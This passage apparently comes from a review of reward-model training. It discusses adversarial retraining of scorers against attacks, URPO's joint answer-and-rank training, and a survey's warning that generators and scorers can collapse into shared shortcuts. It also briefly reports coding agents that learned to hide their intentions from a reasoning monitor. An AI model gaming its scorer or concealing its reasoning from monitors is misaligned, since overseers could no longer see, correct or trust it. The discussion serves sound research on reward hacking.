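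After two rounds of retraining, the attacks no longer succeeded. In a test with real preference data, a generator trained on the new scorer kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary scorer. In a test with a gold scorer, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that a team can stop training late without losing much quality. The full process took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the generator worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another.

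The method needs no new human labels because it treats the second scorer's low rating as a sign of low quality. If that scorer is wrong about an unusual but good answer, the retraining makes the target scorer wrong too. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that an answer both scorers overrate never enters the data.

### The warning about shared shortcuts

In their survey, Wang and colleagues warn that when a generator and scorer adapt closely to each other without outside information, the loop can collapse into "shared shortcuts". They recommend anchoring the loop with human preference data or retraining the scorer adversarially.

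The main evidence the survey cites doesn't show such a collapse. In *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model both to answer questions and to rank its own answers. When the training data included human preferences and reasoning problems, the model scored 85.15 on RewardBench, a test of how well a model picks the better of two answers. Without the preference data, it scored 62.39, which is weak but slightly better than its score of 57.22 before training. Lu and colleagues didn't report how well that version answered questions, so we can't tell whether it had learned a shortcut that served both roles.

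The complete method's results favour joint training. The method scored 44.84 on an instruction-following test, compared with 42.24 for a generator trained with a separate frozen scorer, and its average on mathematics was three points higher.

The survey also describes coding agents that learned to hide their intentions after training penalised them for what a monitor found in their written reasoning. The experiment shows a generator adapting to its monitor, which is only half of the process described in the warning.

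Chen and Pan's image judge is a better example, because it gained less and less from retraining on its own labels. The warning is therefore reasonable, but of the survey's two remedies, human labels are stronger than adversarial retraining that depends on disagreement between scorers. Such retraining can't find a mistake that all the scorers make, while human labels can reveal it if the people labeling don't make the same mistake.
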